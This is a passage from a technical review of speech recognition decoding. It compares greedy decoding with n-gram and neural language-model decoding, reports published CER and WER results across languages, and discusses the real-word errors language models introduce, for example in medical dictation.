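Bataev and colleagues illustrate the structure with a model built from one sentence, "the cat sat on the mat". "The" occurs twice, followed once by "cat" and once by "mat", so each has a probability of one half after "the", and every other word has a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a decoder using this model could never output "the sat", however strong the acoustic evidence for it. A model built from a huge collection of text would also have this problem, because the collection would still lack most of the sentences people will say.

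Smoothing solves this by moving some probability from sequences that occur in the text to those that don't. One method, absolute discounting, subtracts a fixed amount from every count. With a discount of 0.5, the probabilities of "cat" and "mat" after "the" each fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The remaining words share the freed 0.5 in proportion to how common they are, so "the" gets 0.25 and "sat" and "on" get 0.125 each. "The the" is now as probable as "the cat", because six words are too little text for good estimates. Another method, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, mixes the estimate from the long context with estimates from shorter ones.

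In the model that Bataev and colleagues describe, the software first looks up a word together with its full context. If that sequence isn't in the table, the software drops the earliest word of the context, adds a stored penalty and tries again. A word that isn't in the table at all gets the probability of a special unknown-word entry.

The amount of text used to train the language model varies as much as the beam width. The n-gram model in *Deep Speech* was trained on 220 million phrases, while the speech data typically had no more than 3 million utterances. Zolkepli had a median of only 3,213 sentences per language. Grigoryan and colleagues found that decoders with word-level models did poorly on medical speech, for which they had little text, and recommend n-grams of text pieces when text is scarce.

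An n-gram model also predicts each word from only the few words before it. If a drug's name comes six words before the dose, a 4-gram model can't use it to estimate whether fifteen or fifty milligrams is more likely. It can still score "fifty" higher, because "fifty milligrams" may be more common in its training text.

### Word lists

A decoder can also restrict its output to a fixed list of words. Hannun and colleagues, who used a list of 20,000 words, treat this as an extreme kind of language model. Whenever the search is about to add a space, it looks up the word it has just completed. A word on the list gets a probability of 1, and any other string gets 0, which removes it from the search.

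A decoder restricted to a word list can't output misspellings like "fiften", but it also can't output a drug or place name missing from the list, however clearly someone says it. Likhomanenko, Synnaeve and Collobert avoided this restriction with a character-level language model, which can score any string of letters. They used n-grams of up to 20 characters because five characters span only about one word.

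### During the search or afterwards

The methods described so far use the language model during the search, which is called shallow fusion. The alternative is rescoring, in which a first search produces a list of candidates (an n-best list) or a compact network of them (a lattice), and the language model then re-ranks the candidates.

Because rescoring applies the language model to only a few complete sentences, the model can be much larger and can use the words that follow as well as those that come before. But rescoring can only choose among the results of the first search, as Jung and colleagues point out. Suppose someone dictates "fifteen milligrams" and the first search returns only "fifty milligrams", "fifty milligram" and "fifty milligrams a". Even a perfect language model can't restore "fifteen", because it isn't on the list. A longer list makes this kind of error less likely, though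 still possible.

Fusion can also lose the right word. In the algorithm of Hannun and colleagues, a word-level language model affects scores only when the search reaches a space. If the beginning of a long drug name has a low acoustic score, the search may drop it before the language model can raise its score. Language models over characters or text pieces affect scores earlier.

Jung and colleagues tried to give fusion one of the advantages of rescoring, which is access to later words. They first decoded the recording greedily, then used that rough transcript to look ahead during the fusion search. An ordinary search left "tusday august eighteenth" uncorrected, while theirs changed "tusday" to "tuesday".

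Fusion doesn't require a beam. Bataev and colleagues add n-gram scores to a CTC recogniser's symbols in each slice and then take the best one, without keeping a list of alternatives. If the acoustic model prefers a blank or a repeat of the previous symbol, their method keeps that choice, because neither adds anything to the text. This is greedy decoding, as they call it, but it also uses a language model, so a paper that reports a "greedy" result may still have used one.

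### Built-in language models

Greedy decoding of a CTC recogniser comes close to using acoustic evidence alone. Once the network has processed the audio, the probabilities in one slice don't depend on the symbol chosen in another. Having just written "descend to nine" doesn't affect which word the decoder writes next. Zolkepli describes a CTC model as writing each slice "without knowing which words exist".

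That is slightly too strong, because a modern network combines information from many slices before it fills in the table. *Mask The Bias* (2023) argues that CTC recognisers learn a language model inadvertently in this way. Yang and colleagues tested the idea. They trained a small language model to imitate a CTC recogniser's output, then subtracted its score when they added an external one:

score = log p_acoustic + λ₁ · log p_external − λ₂ · log p_built-in

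The weights λ₁ and λ₂ play the same role as α. The subtraction keeps the decoder from counting the same preference twice. On TED talks, which differed from the recogniser's training data, the WER was 14.7% with an estimate of the built-in model that ignored the preceding text and 13.8% with the best estimate that used the preceding text. This difference is good evidence that the recogniser had learned something about which symbols follow which. On audiobooks like those it was trained on, the choice of estimate made almost no difference, and Yang and colleagues assume that the built-in model is fairly weak.

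Encoder–decoder recognisers such as Whisper work differently. An encoder processes the audio, and a decoder then writes the text piece by piece. Each piece depends on the audio and on everything the decoder has already written:

p(text) = p(piece 1 | audio) × p(piece 2 | audio, piece 1) × p(piece 3 | audio, pieces 1 and 2) × …

Greedy decoding still takes the most probable piece at each step, but that probability includes what the decoder has learned about language. In the invented example, the decoder would output a single number in place of the separate acoustic and language-model rows. An engineer couldn't switch the language model off by setting α to zero, because there is no α. An early mistake can also lead to others, since the wrong word becomes part of the context for the next word.

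Transducers, another type of model, combine the encoder's output with that of a small network that processes the text so far. In one version that Bataev and colleagues tested, this network uses only the last two text pieces. Their results suggest that the network has a modest influence. With one kind of transducer, subtracting an estimate of the built-in language model lowered the WER on spoken commands from 20.82% to 19.79%, but did not improve it on financial calls.

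Recognisers whose decoder is a large language model (LLM) have the strongest built-in language models. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from ordinary encoder–decoder systems because their decoder has already been trained on large amounts of text and can work as a language model on its own. Greedy decoding of such a recogniser is therefore very different from transcription based on the acoustics alone.

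### Recognisers in use in 2025 and 2026

All four types are in use today. The table compares the open models that were on Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard in March 2026 with the 29 multilingual models in Zolkepli's later study.

| Type of decoder | Earlier text that affects the next piece | Leaderboard | Zolkepli |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTC | None directly | 26 | 6 |
| Transducer | Some or all, through a small network | 8 | 2 |
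| Encoder–decoder | All | 32 | 9 |
| LLM | All, after training on large text collections | 12 | 12 |

The leaderboard counts a few hybrid models twice, and Zolkepli added some general assistants that aren't primarily recognisers, so the columns don't prove a trend. The labels are also inconsistent. Meta's Omnilingual ASR comes in a CTC version and one that Keren and colleagues call "LLM-ASR", because its decoder has the same design as an LLM. Zolkepli classes LLM-ASR as a language model, while the leaderboard lists it as an ordinary encoder–decoder.

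In March 2026, the most accurate models on the English leaderboard had encoder–decoder or LLM decoders. The best CTC model ranked 34th, with a WER of 7.40% against the leader's 5.42%, but it was about five times as fast. CTC models have since closed much of the accuracy gap. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) presents a CTC recogniser that was the fastest model on the leaderboard on 4 September 2026. A companion model trained on more data was 0.7% behind the most accurate system.

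CTC is also used in medicine. In *MedASR*, Wu, Variani and colleagues (2026) describe a Google recogniser for doctors' dictation and call writing "hypo-" for "hyper-" a safety failure. Google's *Model documentation* for the recogniser gives results for both greedy decoding and decoding with a 6-gram language model, so a hospital that adopts it has to choose between the two.

The distinction between CTC and the other types is becoming less sharp, as IBM's recogniser shows. Halfway through its 16 layers, the network makes a provisional prediction of the text and feeds it into the next layer. For part of the training, Kingsbury and colleagues also paired the network with a decoder that learned to imitate an IBM text LLM, and they then removed the decoder. Both steps improved accuracy slightly, lowering WER by an average of 0.17 and 0.08 points. The finished system runs no language model when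 it decodes greedily, but the LLM has already had some influence on its acoustic probabilities.

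## Experiments that decode the same audio with and without a language model

The most direct way to measure the effect of a language model is to save the acoustic model's output for a set of recordings, decode it once greedily and once with the language model, and score both texts against the same reference transcripts. Both texts then share the same speakers, acoustic probabilities and normalisation rules, so any difference in CER or WER comes from the decoding.

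In most published comparisons, adding a language model lowers both WER and CER, and it lowers WER by a larger fraction. The reduction in WER ranges from zero to nearly 30 points, and some language models make the transcripts worse.

### The first results

The early experiments used the Wall Street Journal corpus, a collection of newspaper articles read aloud. *Towards End-To-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves and Jaitly, 2014) reports a CTC network that had a WER of 27.3% on its own. Restricting its output to a list of allowed words lowered the WER to 21.9%, and a trigram language model lowered it to 8.2%.

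That is a fall of 70%, but some of the improvement may come from an older type of recogniser. Hannun and colleagues point out that Graves and Jaitly added the language model by rescoring that recogniser's candidates. A good recogniser's list of candidates already leaves out most of the possible mistakes.

Hannun and colleagues therefore decoded their network's output from scratch with prefix beam search. They trained the network on 81 hours of the same corpus and compared greedy decoding with two searches, one restricted to a list of 20,000 words and one that used a bigram model.

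| Decoding | CER | WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| Word list | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Bigram model | 5.7% | 14.1% |

The greedy output had nine in ten characters right but more than a third of its words wrong. According to Hannun and colleagues, many of these words were nearly correct but broke the irregular rules of English spelling. The conditions suited the language model, which was the standard one supplied with the corpus. The test speech used the same 20,000-word vocabulary as the decoder, so words missing from the decoder's vocabulary were hardly a problem.

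### Recent results in languages with little data

Zolkepli ran the most carefully controlled of the recent comparisons, on the 50 low-resource languages described earlier. The three recognisers were MMS and the CTC version of Omnilingual ASR, both from Meta, and w2v-BERT 2.0. All three had been trained on recordings in more than a hundred languages, and Zolkepli trained them further on at most 1,000 clips per language, 82 hours in all.

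Zolkepli built a word 4-gram model for each language from the transcripts of up to 4,000 clips, after removing every sentence that also occurred in the test or tuning recordings. This left a median of 30,102 words per language, and the smallest set had 96 sentences. The beam width was 64, and each recogniser used the same language-model weight and word bonus for all 50 languages.

Both decodings started from the same saved output, and each language counted equally in the averages:

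| Recogniser | CER, greedy | CER, 4-gram | WER, greedy | WER, 4-gram | Fall in WER (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMS 1B | 11.1% | 9.8% | 40.1% | 34.4% | 5.7 points (4.8 to 6.4) |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 12.7% | 11.3% | 44.8% | 38.8% | 6.0 points (5.0 to 6.7) |
| Omnilingual CTC 1B | 12.0% | 10.8% | 43.1% | 38.3% | 4.8 points (4.1 to 5.4) |

The intervals, which Zolkepli calculated by resampling speakers, are far from zero, and the three recognisers gained about the same amount. A few thousand sentences of text are therefore enough for a real improvement but not for a usable transcript, since about a third of the words were still wrong. In the median language, 20.7% of the test words never occurred in the language model's training text, and in one language 68.8% didn't. The language model can't help the recogniser find such a word and usually makes it less likely to be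 chosen.

Even these gains may be somewhat inflated, because the language model was trained on text from the same collections as the test recordings, some of which are Bible readings with a repetitive vocabulary. Text from elsewhere would probably have helped less.

The gain can be several times as large when the language model is trained on more text. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025) built a 5-gram model for Luganda, a language of Uganda, from 9.2 million words, about 300 times as many as Zolkepli had for the median language. Adding it to a version of w2v-BERT that they had trained on 100 hours of Luganda speech cut the WER from 41.77% to 18.96% and the CER from 7.89% to 4.22%.

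Ilyas and Jayatilleke (2026), in *From Sinhala to Dhivehi*, report an even larger effect for Dhivehi. They compared six training set-ups, some of which added speech in Sinhala, a related language, or Turkish, an unrelated one. A 5-gram language model lowered WER by 24 to 29 percentage points in all six. With Dhivehi speech alone, WER fell from 41.27% to 13.50% and CER from 6.19% to 3.02%. They built the language model from transcriptions, and if these included any test sentences, part of the gain comes from that overlap.

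### Why WER falls further than CER

In an invented transcript of 100 five-letter words, greedy decoding gets one letter wrong in each of 30 words and four letters wrong in each of five others that a cough obscured. That makes 50 wrong letters out of 500, a CER of 10% if spaces don't count, and 35 wrong words, a WER of 35%.

The language model now corrects 20 of the 30 near misses. It turns the other ten into different words with two wrong letters each, and it cannot correct the five obscured words. The transcript is left with 15 wrong words and 40 wrong letters, so WER has fallen by 57%, to 15%, but CER by only 20%, to 8%.

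In this example, near misses are the easiest errors to correct, because few real words are close to "tusday", and each correction removes a whole word error by fixing one character. When the language model makes the wrong correction, it replaces a near miss with a complete word that may be further from the right one. This can add character errors, but the WER stays the same because the word was already wrong.

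The Wall Street Journal figures fit this account. Applied to the CER of each output, the earlier formula for independent errors predicts a WER for five-letter words of 41% with greedy decoding, 36% with the word list and 25% with the bigram model. Hannun and colleagues observed 35.8%, 24.4% and 14.1%. The observed WER was close to the prediction for greedy decoding but little more than half of it for the bigram model, so the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer words.

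Dividing CER by WER gives a rough measure of how many characters are wrong in each wrong word. This ratio depends on the language's average word length, but its change between two decodings of the same recordings doesn't.

| Comparison | Fall in CER | Fall in WER | Change in wrong characters per wrong word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall Street Journal, bigram | 43% | 61% | +45% |
| Dhivehi, 5-gram | 51% | 67% | +49% |
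| Luganda, w2v-BERT, 5-gram | 47% | 55% | +18% |
| 50 languages, MMS, 4-gram | 12% | 14% | +3% |

The last row hardly changes. A likely reason is that Zolkepli's language models had such small vocabularies. When the correct word is missing from a model's training text, decoding with that model tends to leave a nearly correct word uncorrected.

The number of wrong words at a given CER therefore depends partly on the decoding. The greedy Dhivehi output had a CER of 6.19%, with about two words in five wrong. The Wall Street Journal output with the bigram model had a CER of 5.7%, with about one word in seven wrong. The decoding doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two languages also differ, for instance in word length. But anyone estimating the number of wrong words from a published CER needs to know how the researchers decoded the audio.

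CER can even rise while WER falls. If the ten replacement words in the invented transcript had all five letters wrong instead of two, the CER would rise from 10% to 14%, and the WER would still fall to 15%. Nahabwe and colleagues found this in Wolof, a language of Senegal, with w2v-BERT trained on five hours of speech. The language model lowered the WER from 43.5% to 39.13% but raised the CER from 16.07% to 19%, so an engineer's decision to keep it would depend on which metric they used.

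Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger (2026), in *Hard to Be Heard*, report a smaller disagreement for Rutul, an endangered language of the Caucasus. A word 3-gram model lowered the WER from 72.5% to 69.7% but raised the CER from 19.8% to 20.6%. The test had only 90 sentences, so either change could be due to chance.

### When the language model makes transcripts worse

Nahabwe and colleagues tested two recognisers, w2v-BERT and XLS-R, in 12 languages with between one and 400 hours of training speech, each time with and without a 5-gram model. That gives 136 pairs of results. WER fell in 111 of them, stayed the same in four and rose in 21. Some of the rises are large:

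| Language and recogniser (20 hours of training speech) | CER, no language model | CER, 5-gram | WER, no language model | WER, 5-gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bemba, XLS-R | 14% | 16% | 49.63% | 60.72% |
| Bemba, w2v-BERT | 12% | 13% | 43.76% | 42.43% |
| Lingala, XLS-R | 6.7% | 10.54% | 22.16% | 28.19% |
| Lingala, w2v-BERT | 10.97% | 9.15% | 28.78% | 25.36% |
| Bambara, XLS-R | 8.9% | 8.8% | 20.0% | 17.5% |
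| Bambara, w2v-BERT | 16.3% | 26% | 36.8% | 50.2% |

Nahabwe and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to a mismatch between the text and the speech. They had collected news, religious texts and material on health, education and farming, while the Bemba recordings and some of the Bambara ones were conversation or other spontaneous speech. A language model built from news reports gives low scores to conversational speech, and a decoder that relies on it will replace words people said with words the model scores higher.

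Mismatch probably explains part of this pattern, but it can't explain all of it. In Bambara the language model harmed w2v-BERT and helped XLS-R, and in Lingala it did the reverse, even though both recognisers in each language used text from the same collection and were tested on the same recordings. The amount of text doesn't explain the pattern either. Lingala had 9.0 million words, almost as many as Luganda, where both recognisers gained more than 20 points at 20 hours.

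The language model's weight is a plausible explanation, since a setting that suits one recogniser often doesn't suit another. Nahabwe and colleagues name the software and the kind of n-gram model but give no weights. In their Shona results, between five and ten hours of training speech, the WER of w2v-BERT fell only from 28.91% to 27.23% without the language model, but from 27.60% to 12.92% with it. The larger drop looks more like a change of settings than an effect of training.

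The evidence that mismatched text does harm is clearer in English. In *Supplementary Resources and Analysis for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025), Rossenbach, Schmitt and colleagues built 4-gram models for Loquacious, a dataset that combines several kinds of English speech. They then added the much larger text collection that comes with LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. They measured how well the new model fitted each kind of speech by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses among at each point.

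On audiobook sentences, the extra text lowered perplexity from 211 to 149. On Yodas, a collection of speech from YouTube, it raised perplexity from 187 to 243. WER improved slightly on the audiobooks, got slightly worse on Yodas and stayed the same elsewhere. The larger language model took up 20 times as much storage as the smallest one.

A language model trained on too little text usually does less damage than one trained on the wrong text, because a small model has little influence either way. Besides Rutul, Akavarapu and colleagues studied Archi, a neighbouring language with a few thousand speakers. They had 45 minutes of training speech in Archi and 75 in Rutul, and built the 3-gram models from the transcripts. In Archi, adding the language model lowered WER from 47.9% to 46.5% and didn't change CER.

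Poor tuning can raise the WER by anywhere from a fraction of a point to several points. Rossenbach and colleagues decoded the output of a CTC recogniser with weights tuned on all their kinds of speech together, and got a WER of 17.2% on Yodas. Weights tuned for Yodas alone gave 16.6%. Greedy decoding gave 21.1%, so the shared weights still provided most of the benefit.

Ilyas and Jayatilleke's decoder was much more fragile. Doubling the beam width from 64 to 128 raised the WER by about ten points in every configuration they tested. They suggest that the wider search kept candidates with weak acoustic support. But a wider beam normally helps, as it did on the medical recordings in the previous section, because it finds texts with higher combined scores. If those texts are worse transcripts, the scoring is flawed. The most likely cause is a bad setting for the weight or the length bonus, which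 the narrower beam may have hidden.

### Strong recognisers and very noisy recordings

A language model has little to correct when the recogniser makes few mistakes. When Nahabwe and colleagues trained w2v-BERT on 50 hours of Afrikaans speech, its WER was 3.23% without a language model and 3.26% with one. When the model was trained on only one hour of Afrikaans, adding the language model lowered WER from 22.70% to 19.69%.

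They conclude more generally that gains shrink once a recogniser has been trained on over 100 hours of speech, but their Luganda results don't fit this. The gain for w2v-BERT grew from 17.5 points at one hour to 23.5 points at 200 hours, where the recogniser still had a WER of 39.75% without a language model. The gain seems to depend less on training hours than on how many correctable errors are left.

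English CTC recognisers have improved a great deal since 2014. Bataev and colleagues trained one on 960 hours of audiobooks and tested it on the Wall Street Journal recordings that Hannun and colleagues had used. Greedy decoding gave a WER of 7.71%, lower than Graves and Jaitly got with a trigram model. A beam search with an n-gram model lowered the WER from 7.71% to 5.14%. This is still a reduction of a third, though smaller than the 61% reduction Hannun and colleagues got.

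Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, investigated where the remaining gain comes from, using a small CTC recogniser and the harder LibriSpeech recordings. On the development recordings, greedy decoding had a WER of 6.02%. Novosad then took up to 128 candidate texts per recording from the network's output and found that choosing the best candidate for each recording would have given a WER of 3.53%. The candidates therefore included better transcripts than greedy decoding produced, and the problem was to identify them.

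Novosad tried eleven ways of choosing among 16 candidate transcripts per recording using only acoustic information, and none was significantly better than greedy decoding. As the list grew from four candidates to 128, the rank correlation between the acoustic score and the number of errors weakened from −0.57 to −0.27.

The next attempt used RoBERTa, a neural language model that scores each word using the words on both sides of it. Novosad turned these scores into probabilities and chose the candidate with the lowest expected CER, treating each of the other candidates in turn as the possible correct transcript. On separate test recordings, this cut the WER from 5.96% to 5.42%, a gain of 0.54 points (95% interval 0.44 to 0.63). The improvement is reliable but small, less than half of what always choosing the best candidate would have gained.

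Bataev and colleagues found that a beam search without a language model changed nothing. Together with the previous result, this is good evidence that the gain comes from knowledge of language rather than from a more extensive search. It also suggests that a CTC recogniser's own scores are of limited use for telling a correct transcript from a nearly correct one.

Novosad repeated the test without retuning under 13 conditions, with two recognisers, three kinds of speech and several levels of noise. The language model helped significantly in 11 of them. One exception was speech from the European Parliament, where greedy decoding had already found the best available candidate for 91.5% of the recordings. The other was speech with equally loud noise, where the candidates were too poor for a better choice among them to help. A language model of this kind therefore can't be relied on to correct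 the transcripts of the worst radio calls, which are the ones a controller would most want help with.

### What the language model costs in speed

Bataev and colleagues measured how much accuracy a recogniser can gain from a language model while keeping the speed of greedy decoding. Their method, NGPU-LM, is the greedy decoding with n-gram scores described earlier. It is fast because a graphics processor looks up the scores of all text pieces at once. They tested a CTC recogniser trained on 24,000 hours of English, with 10-gram models of text pieces built from the same kind of text as each test. Speed is measured in seconds of audio processed per second of computing.

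| Decoding | Commands: WER | Commands: speed | Financial calls: WER | Financial calls: speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 24.88% | 1,175 | 6.75% | 3,311 |
| Greedy with n-gram | 22.66% | 1,152 | 6.34% | 3,108 |
| Beam, no language model | 24.88% | 941 | 6.75% | 1,905 |
| Beam with n-gram | 20.32% | 838 | 4.42% | 1,294 |

Adding the n-gram model to greedy decoding slowed it by 2% on the commands and 6% on the financial calls. It achieved about half of the beam search's improvement on the commands but less than a fifth on the financial calls. A greedy decoder can't change an earlier word when later words make an alternative more likely under the language model, but a beam search can if it has kept that alternative.

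The trade-off between speed and accuracy is much better for transducers. Beam search with a language model cut one transducer's speed from 996 to 79 on the commands, while greedy decoding with the n-gram model ran at 973. The WER was 22.47% with plain greedy decoding, 20.36% with greedy decoding and the n-gram model, and 19.34% with beam search, so adding the n-gram model to greedy decoding achieved two thirds of beam search's improvement.

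These speeds matter to a company that transcribes thousands of calls at once, but less to a control tower with a handful of radio frequencies. Even the slowest CTC decoder in the table processed 838 seconds of audio per second on one graphics card, with 32 recordings at a time, so the extra computation alone is a weak reason for a tower to skip the beam search. Bataev and colleagues report only WER, so their results don't show whether CER fell by a similar fraction.

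### Reporting both decodings

The choice of decoding can also change which of two recognisers seems better. Four of Ilyas and Jayatilleke's Dhivehi systems illustrate this:

| Training | WER, no language model | WER, 5-gram | CER, no language model | CER, 5-gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dhivehi only | 41.27% | 13.50% | 6.19% | 3.02% |
| Dhivehi and Sinhala | 42.09% | 13.26% | 6.30% | 3.08% |
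| Dhivehi and Sinhala, with language labels | 42.29% | 18.46% | 6.40% | 3.72% |
| Sinhala audio first, then Dhivehi | 40.54% | 12.89% | 5.95% | 2.70% |

Without the language model, the two systems trained on both languages together are nearly equal, at 42.09% and 42.29%, but with it they are more than five points apart. The system trained only on Dhivehi has a lower WER than the unlabelled mixture without the language model and a higher WER with it, while its CER is lower in both cases. A single column of results would not show this change in ranking. The differences between these two systems are small and reported without confidence intervals, so neither is clearly better.

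A fair report therefore gives CER and WER for the same output decoded with and without a language model. It also gives the language-model weight, the length bonus, the beam width and the source of the text, because each has affected the results above. Zolkepli's decoding experiment comes close to this standard.

The greedy figure also indicates roughly how well the recogniser can do when the language model doesn't help, for example when a hospital starts to prescribe a drug that is missing from the model's text. The 5-gram model lowered the WER of Ilyas and Jayatilleke's Dhivehi-only system by nearly 28 points, but a user whose speech differs from the transcriptions behind that model may not get the full reduction. A language model can also make the results worse than greedy decoding, as it did with XLS-R in Bemba, where the text that Nahabwe and colleagues had collected raised the WER by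 11 points.

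## Which errors a language model removes and which it introduces

Language-model decoding changes both the number and the kind of errors in a transcript. Many of the wrong words are misspellings when no language model is used, but with one, nearly all are real words, and they often fit the sentence.

### From misspellings to real words

*wav2vec 2.0* (2020) lists transcripts made without a language model. The recogniser misspelled "Christopher" as "crestifer" with ten minutes of transcribed training speech, "cristiffher" with an hour and "chrystepher" with ten hours, but spelled it correctly with 100 hours. Even with 960 hours, it wrote "nutty aroma" as "nuttie aroma". *Mask CTC* (2020) found that a CTC recogniser's errors came mainly from incompletely spelled words.

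Greedy decoding can produce real words too. *wav2vec 2.0* includes a recording of the Italian phrase "il popolo e una bestia". The recogniser trained on ten minutes of English transcribed it as "ilpopular onabestia", and the one trained on 960 hours transcribed it as "you'll pop a lawye on a baistye". More English training made the output look more like English, as one would expect if the network had learned its own language model.

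In *Comparison of Decoding Strategies for CTC Acoustic Models*, Zenkel, Sanabria and colleagues (2017) trained a CTC network on 300 hours of American telephone conversations, decoded its output in several ways, and counted the non-words in the results. In an example they call cherry-picked, the speaker says "he is a police officer". Greedy decoding gave "he'sapolifefolvisere", and a beam search with a character-level neural language model gave "he's a police officer".

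Over the whole test, a simple beam search without a language model produced 6,274 wrong words that were not in the training text. The character-level model reduced this to 199, or 0.5% of the words. Most of these were near misses like "penately" and "discussly". The model could also produce correct words that were not in the training text, such as "disproven" and "peppier".

The overall error rates (per 100 words of the reference) were as follows:

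| Decoding | Substitutions | Insertions | Deletions | WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 26.2 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 37.2% |
| Character-level language model | 16.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 25.1% |
| Word list and word n-grams | 13.0 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 23.6% |

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how many of the wrong words were real words, though Zenkel and colleagues don't do so. If 199 words are 0.5% of the total, 6,274 are about 16%. Greedy decoding produced about 29 wrong words (substitutions and insertions) for every 100 in the reference. If about 16 of those were non-words, the other 13 were real words. With the character-level model there were about 20 wrong words per 100, nearly all of them real. So the number of wrong words fell by about a third, while the number of wrong real words seems to have risen by about half.

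The estimate mixes two decoders, because the 6,274 come from the simple beam search and the error rates from greedy decoding. Some of the rise also comes from splitting strings like "he'sapolifefolvisere" into several words, a few of which will be wrong. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2022) found that extra training and a language model both improved spelling, but that the language model was better at putting spaces in the right places.

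Decoding with the word list also cut deletions (missing words) to less than a quarter of the greedy rate, but it more than tripled insertions (extra words). Zenkel and colleagues had tuned that decoder more aggressively than the others, so a different setting would have given a different balance. But a setting that preserves a quiet "no" in one note can add a "no" that nobody said to another, and WER counts deletions and insertions equally.

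### Words missing from the list

A decoder with a fixed word list can replace an unusual name with a different word. In an audiobook example from *Who Needs Words?*, by Likhomanenko and colleagues, such a decoder turned "fauchelevent", the name of a character in *Les Misérables*, into "lochleven", a Scottish lake. A decoder with the same kind of character-level language model but no word list got the name right.

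In another sentence, King Menahem of Israel "was succeeded by his son pekahiah". The decoder produced "pekah" with the list and "pekaiah" without it. "Pekaiah" is missing only one letter and looks like a slip, but Pekah was a different king of Israel, who overthrew Pekahiah.

Likhomanenko and colleagues scored utterances separately according to whether they contained an out-of-vocabulary word. The table gives WER and then CER, in percent, for the clean and the harder LibriSpeech test recordings:

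| Language model | Clean, all words listed | Clean, a word missing | Harder, all words listed | Harder, a word missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word 4-gram, with list | 4.4 / 1.6 | 11.2 / 3.8 | 13.5 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.8 |
| Character 20-gram, with list | 4.5 / 1.7 | 11.8 / 3.7 | 13.9 / 6.9 | 22.4 / 10.8 |
| Character 20-gram, no list | 4.5 / 1.7 | 9.4 / 3.2 | 13.9 / 6.8 | 21.7 / 10.3 |
| Neural character model, with list | 3.1 / 1.2 | 10.4 / 3.4 | 10.9 / 5.6 | 18.8 / 9.6 |
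| Neural character model, no list | 3.1 / 1.2 | 7.7 / 2.7 | 11.0 / 5.7 | 18.3 / 9.4 |

On clean speech, utterances containing a word missing from the decoder's word list had two to three times the WER of the others. Some of that gap would remain with any decoder, since sentences full of rare names are hard in other ways, so it is fairer to compare decoders on the same utterances. Removing the list lowered the WER on clean utterances with a missing word by 2.4 points for the 20-gram model and 2.7 for the neural one, and made almost no difference to the rest.

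The benefit is much smaller in the overall result because only 6.7% of the clean utterances contained a word missing from the list. Dropping the list lowered the 20-gram model's WER on the full clean test from 5.1% to 4.9%, and its CER from 1.9% to 1.8%. A buyer comparing those figures would have no reason to care about the list, even though it determines whether the system can write a new drug's name.

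Dropping the list doesn't solve the problem either. Without it, the 20-gram decoder got 28.5% of the missing words right on clean speech and 13.5% on the harder recordings. The neural model got 33% and 8%. Most rare names were still wrong, though the decoder could output a spelling close to the sound.

*NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* (Zhou, 2019) reports on a project on dictated notes from two American health systems. Zhou points out that typing errors are often non-words, which a spellchecker can find, while dictation software makes real-word errors because it is limited to its dictionary. In one note, "There is no facial hypomimia" (hypomimia is a loss of facial expression) became "There is no facial Miami". In another, about a patient with bipolar disorder, "She is on lithium" became "She is on lasix".

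"Facial Miami" is nonsense, so any reader will notice it. Lasix is a common diuretic, so "She is on lasix" reads as a normal sentence, and a reader can detect the error only from the rest of the note.

Zhou's team also tried to find such errors automatically. A 4-gram model that flagged suspicious sentences had an F1 score of 81%, a measure that combines the share of faulty sentences it flagged with the share of flagged sentences that were faulty. A second method, which compared each word with the topic of the whole note to catch errors like "lasix", scored only 24%. The errors that read most naturally were probably the hardest for the software to detect, too.

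### Numbers, names and hesitant speech

A language model helps most where the surrounding words narrow down the choice. For example, "descend to" is followed by a number, but nearly any flight level is possible, so the context does little to distinguish "five" from "nine". Numbers therefore probably gain less from a language model than most other words.

*Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) provides data on which errors a language model removes and introduces in about ten hours of French broadcasts. The system is several years older than the 2026 posting, since its computing grant dates from 2021. Its first pass already used a trigram model, so the comparison is between a weaker and a stronger language model. Rescoring with a 4-gram and a neural model lowered WER from 15.45% to 13.24% and CER from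 8.57% to 7.70%.

They then measured how far the recogniser's words were in meaning from the words in the reference, using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. Rescoring reduced the average distance in every word class, but by very different amounts:

| Word class | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
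| Adjectives | 5.08 | 3.41 | 33% |
| Verbs | 6.10 | 4.20 | 31% |
| Nouns | 3.34 | 2.57 | 23% |
| Proper names | 6.72 | 5.82 | 13% |
| Numbers | 2.96 | 2.62 | 11% |

Numbers improved least of all 13 classes, and in relative terms proper names came next. These two classes include doses, flight levels, drug names and place names. The measure probably also understates number errors, because embeddings tend to place numbers close together, so "nine" for "five" counts as a minor error. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the classes, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere, but it fits the reasoning about context.

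Rescoring also made the transcripts of some utterances worse. These utterances contained 1.23 times as many signs of spontaneous speech, such as dropped sounds, broken-off words and hesitations. This matches the losses on conversational Bemba in the previous section. A pilot in an emergency or a frightened patient is more likely than a newsreader to speak this way.

### Whether readers notice

The safety argument against language-model decoding makes three claims: greedy decoding errors often look like misspellings, language-model errors are real words that read well, and readers are more likely to overlook the language-model errors. There is good evidence above for the first two claims. Testing the third requires studies of readers, of which there are a few.

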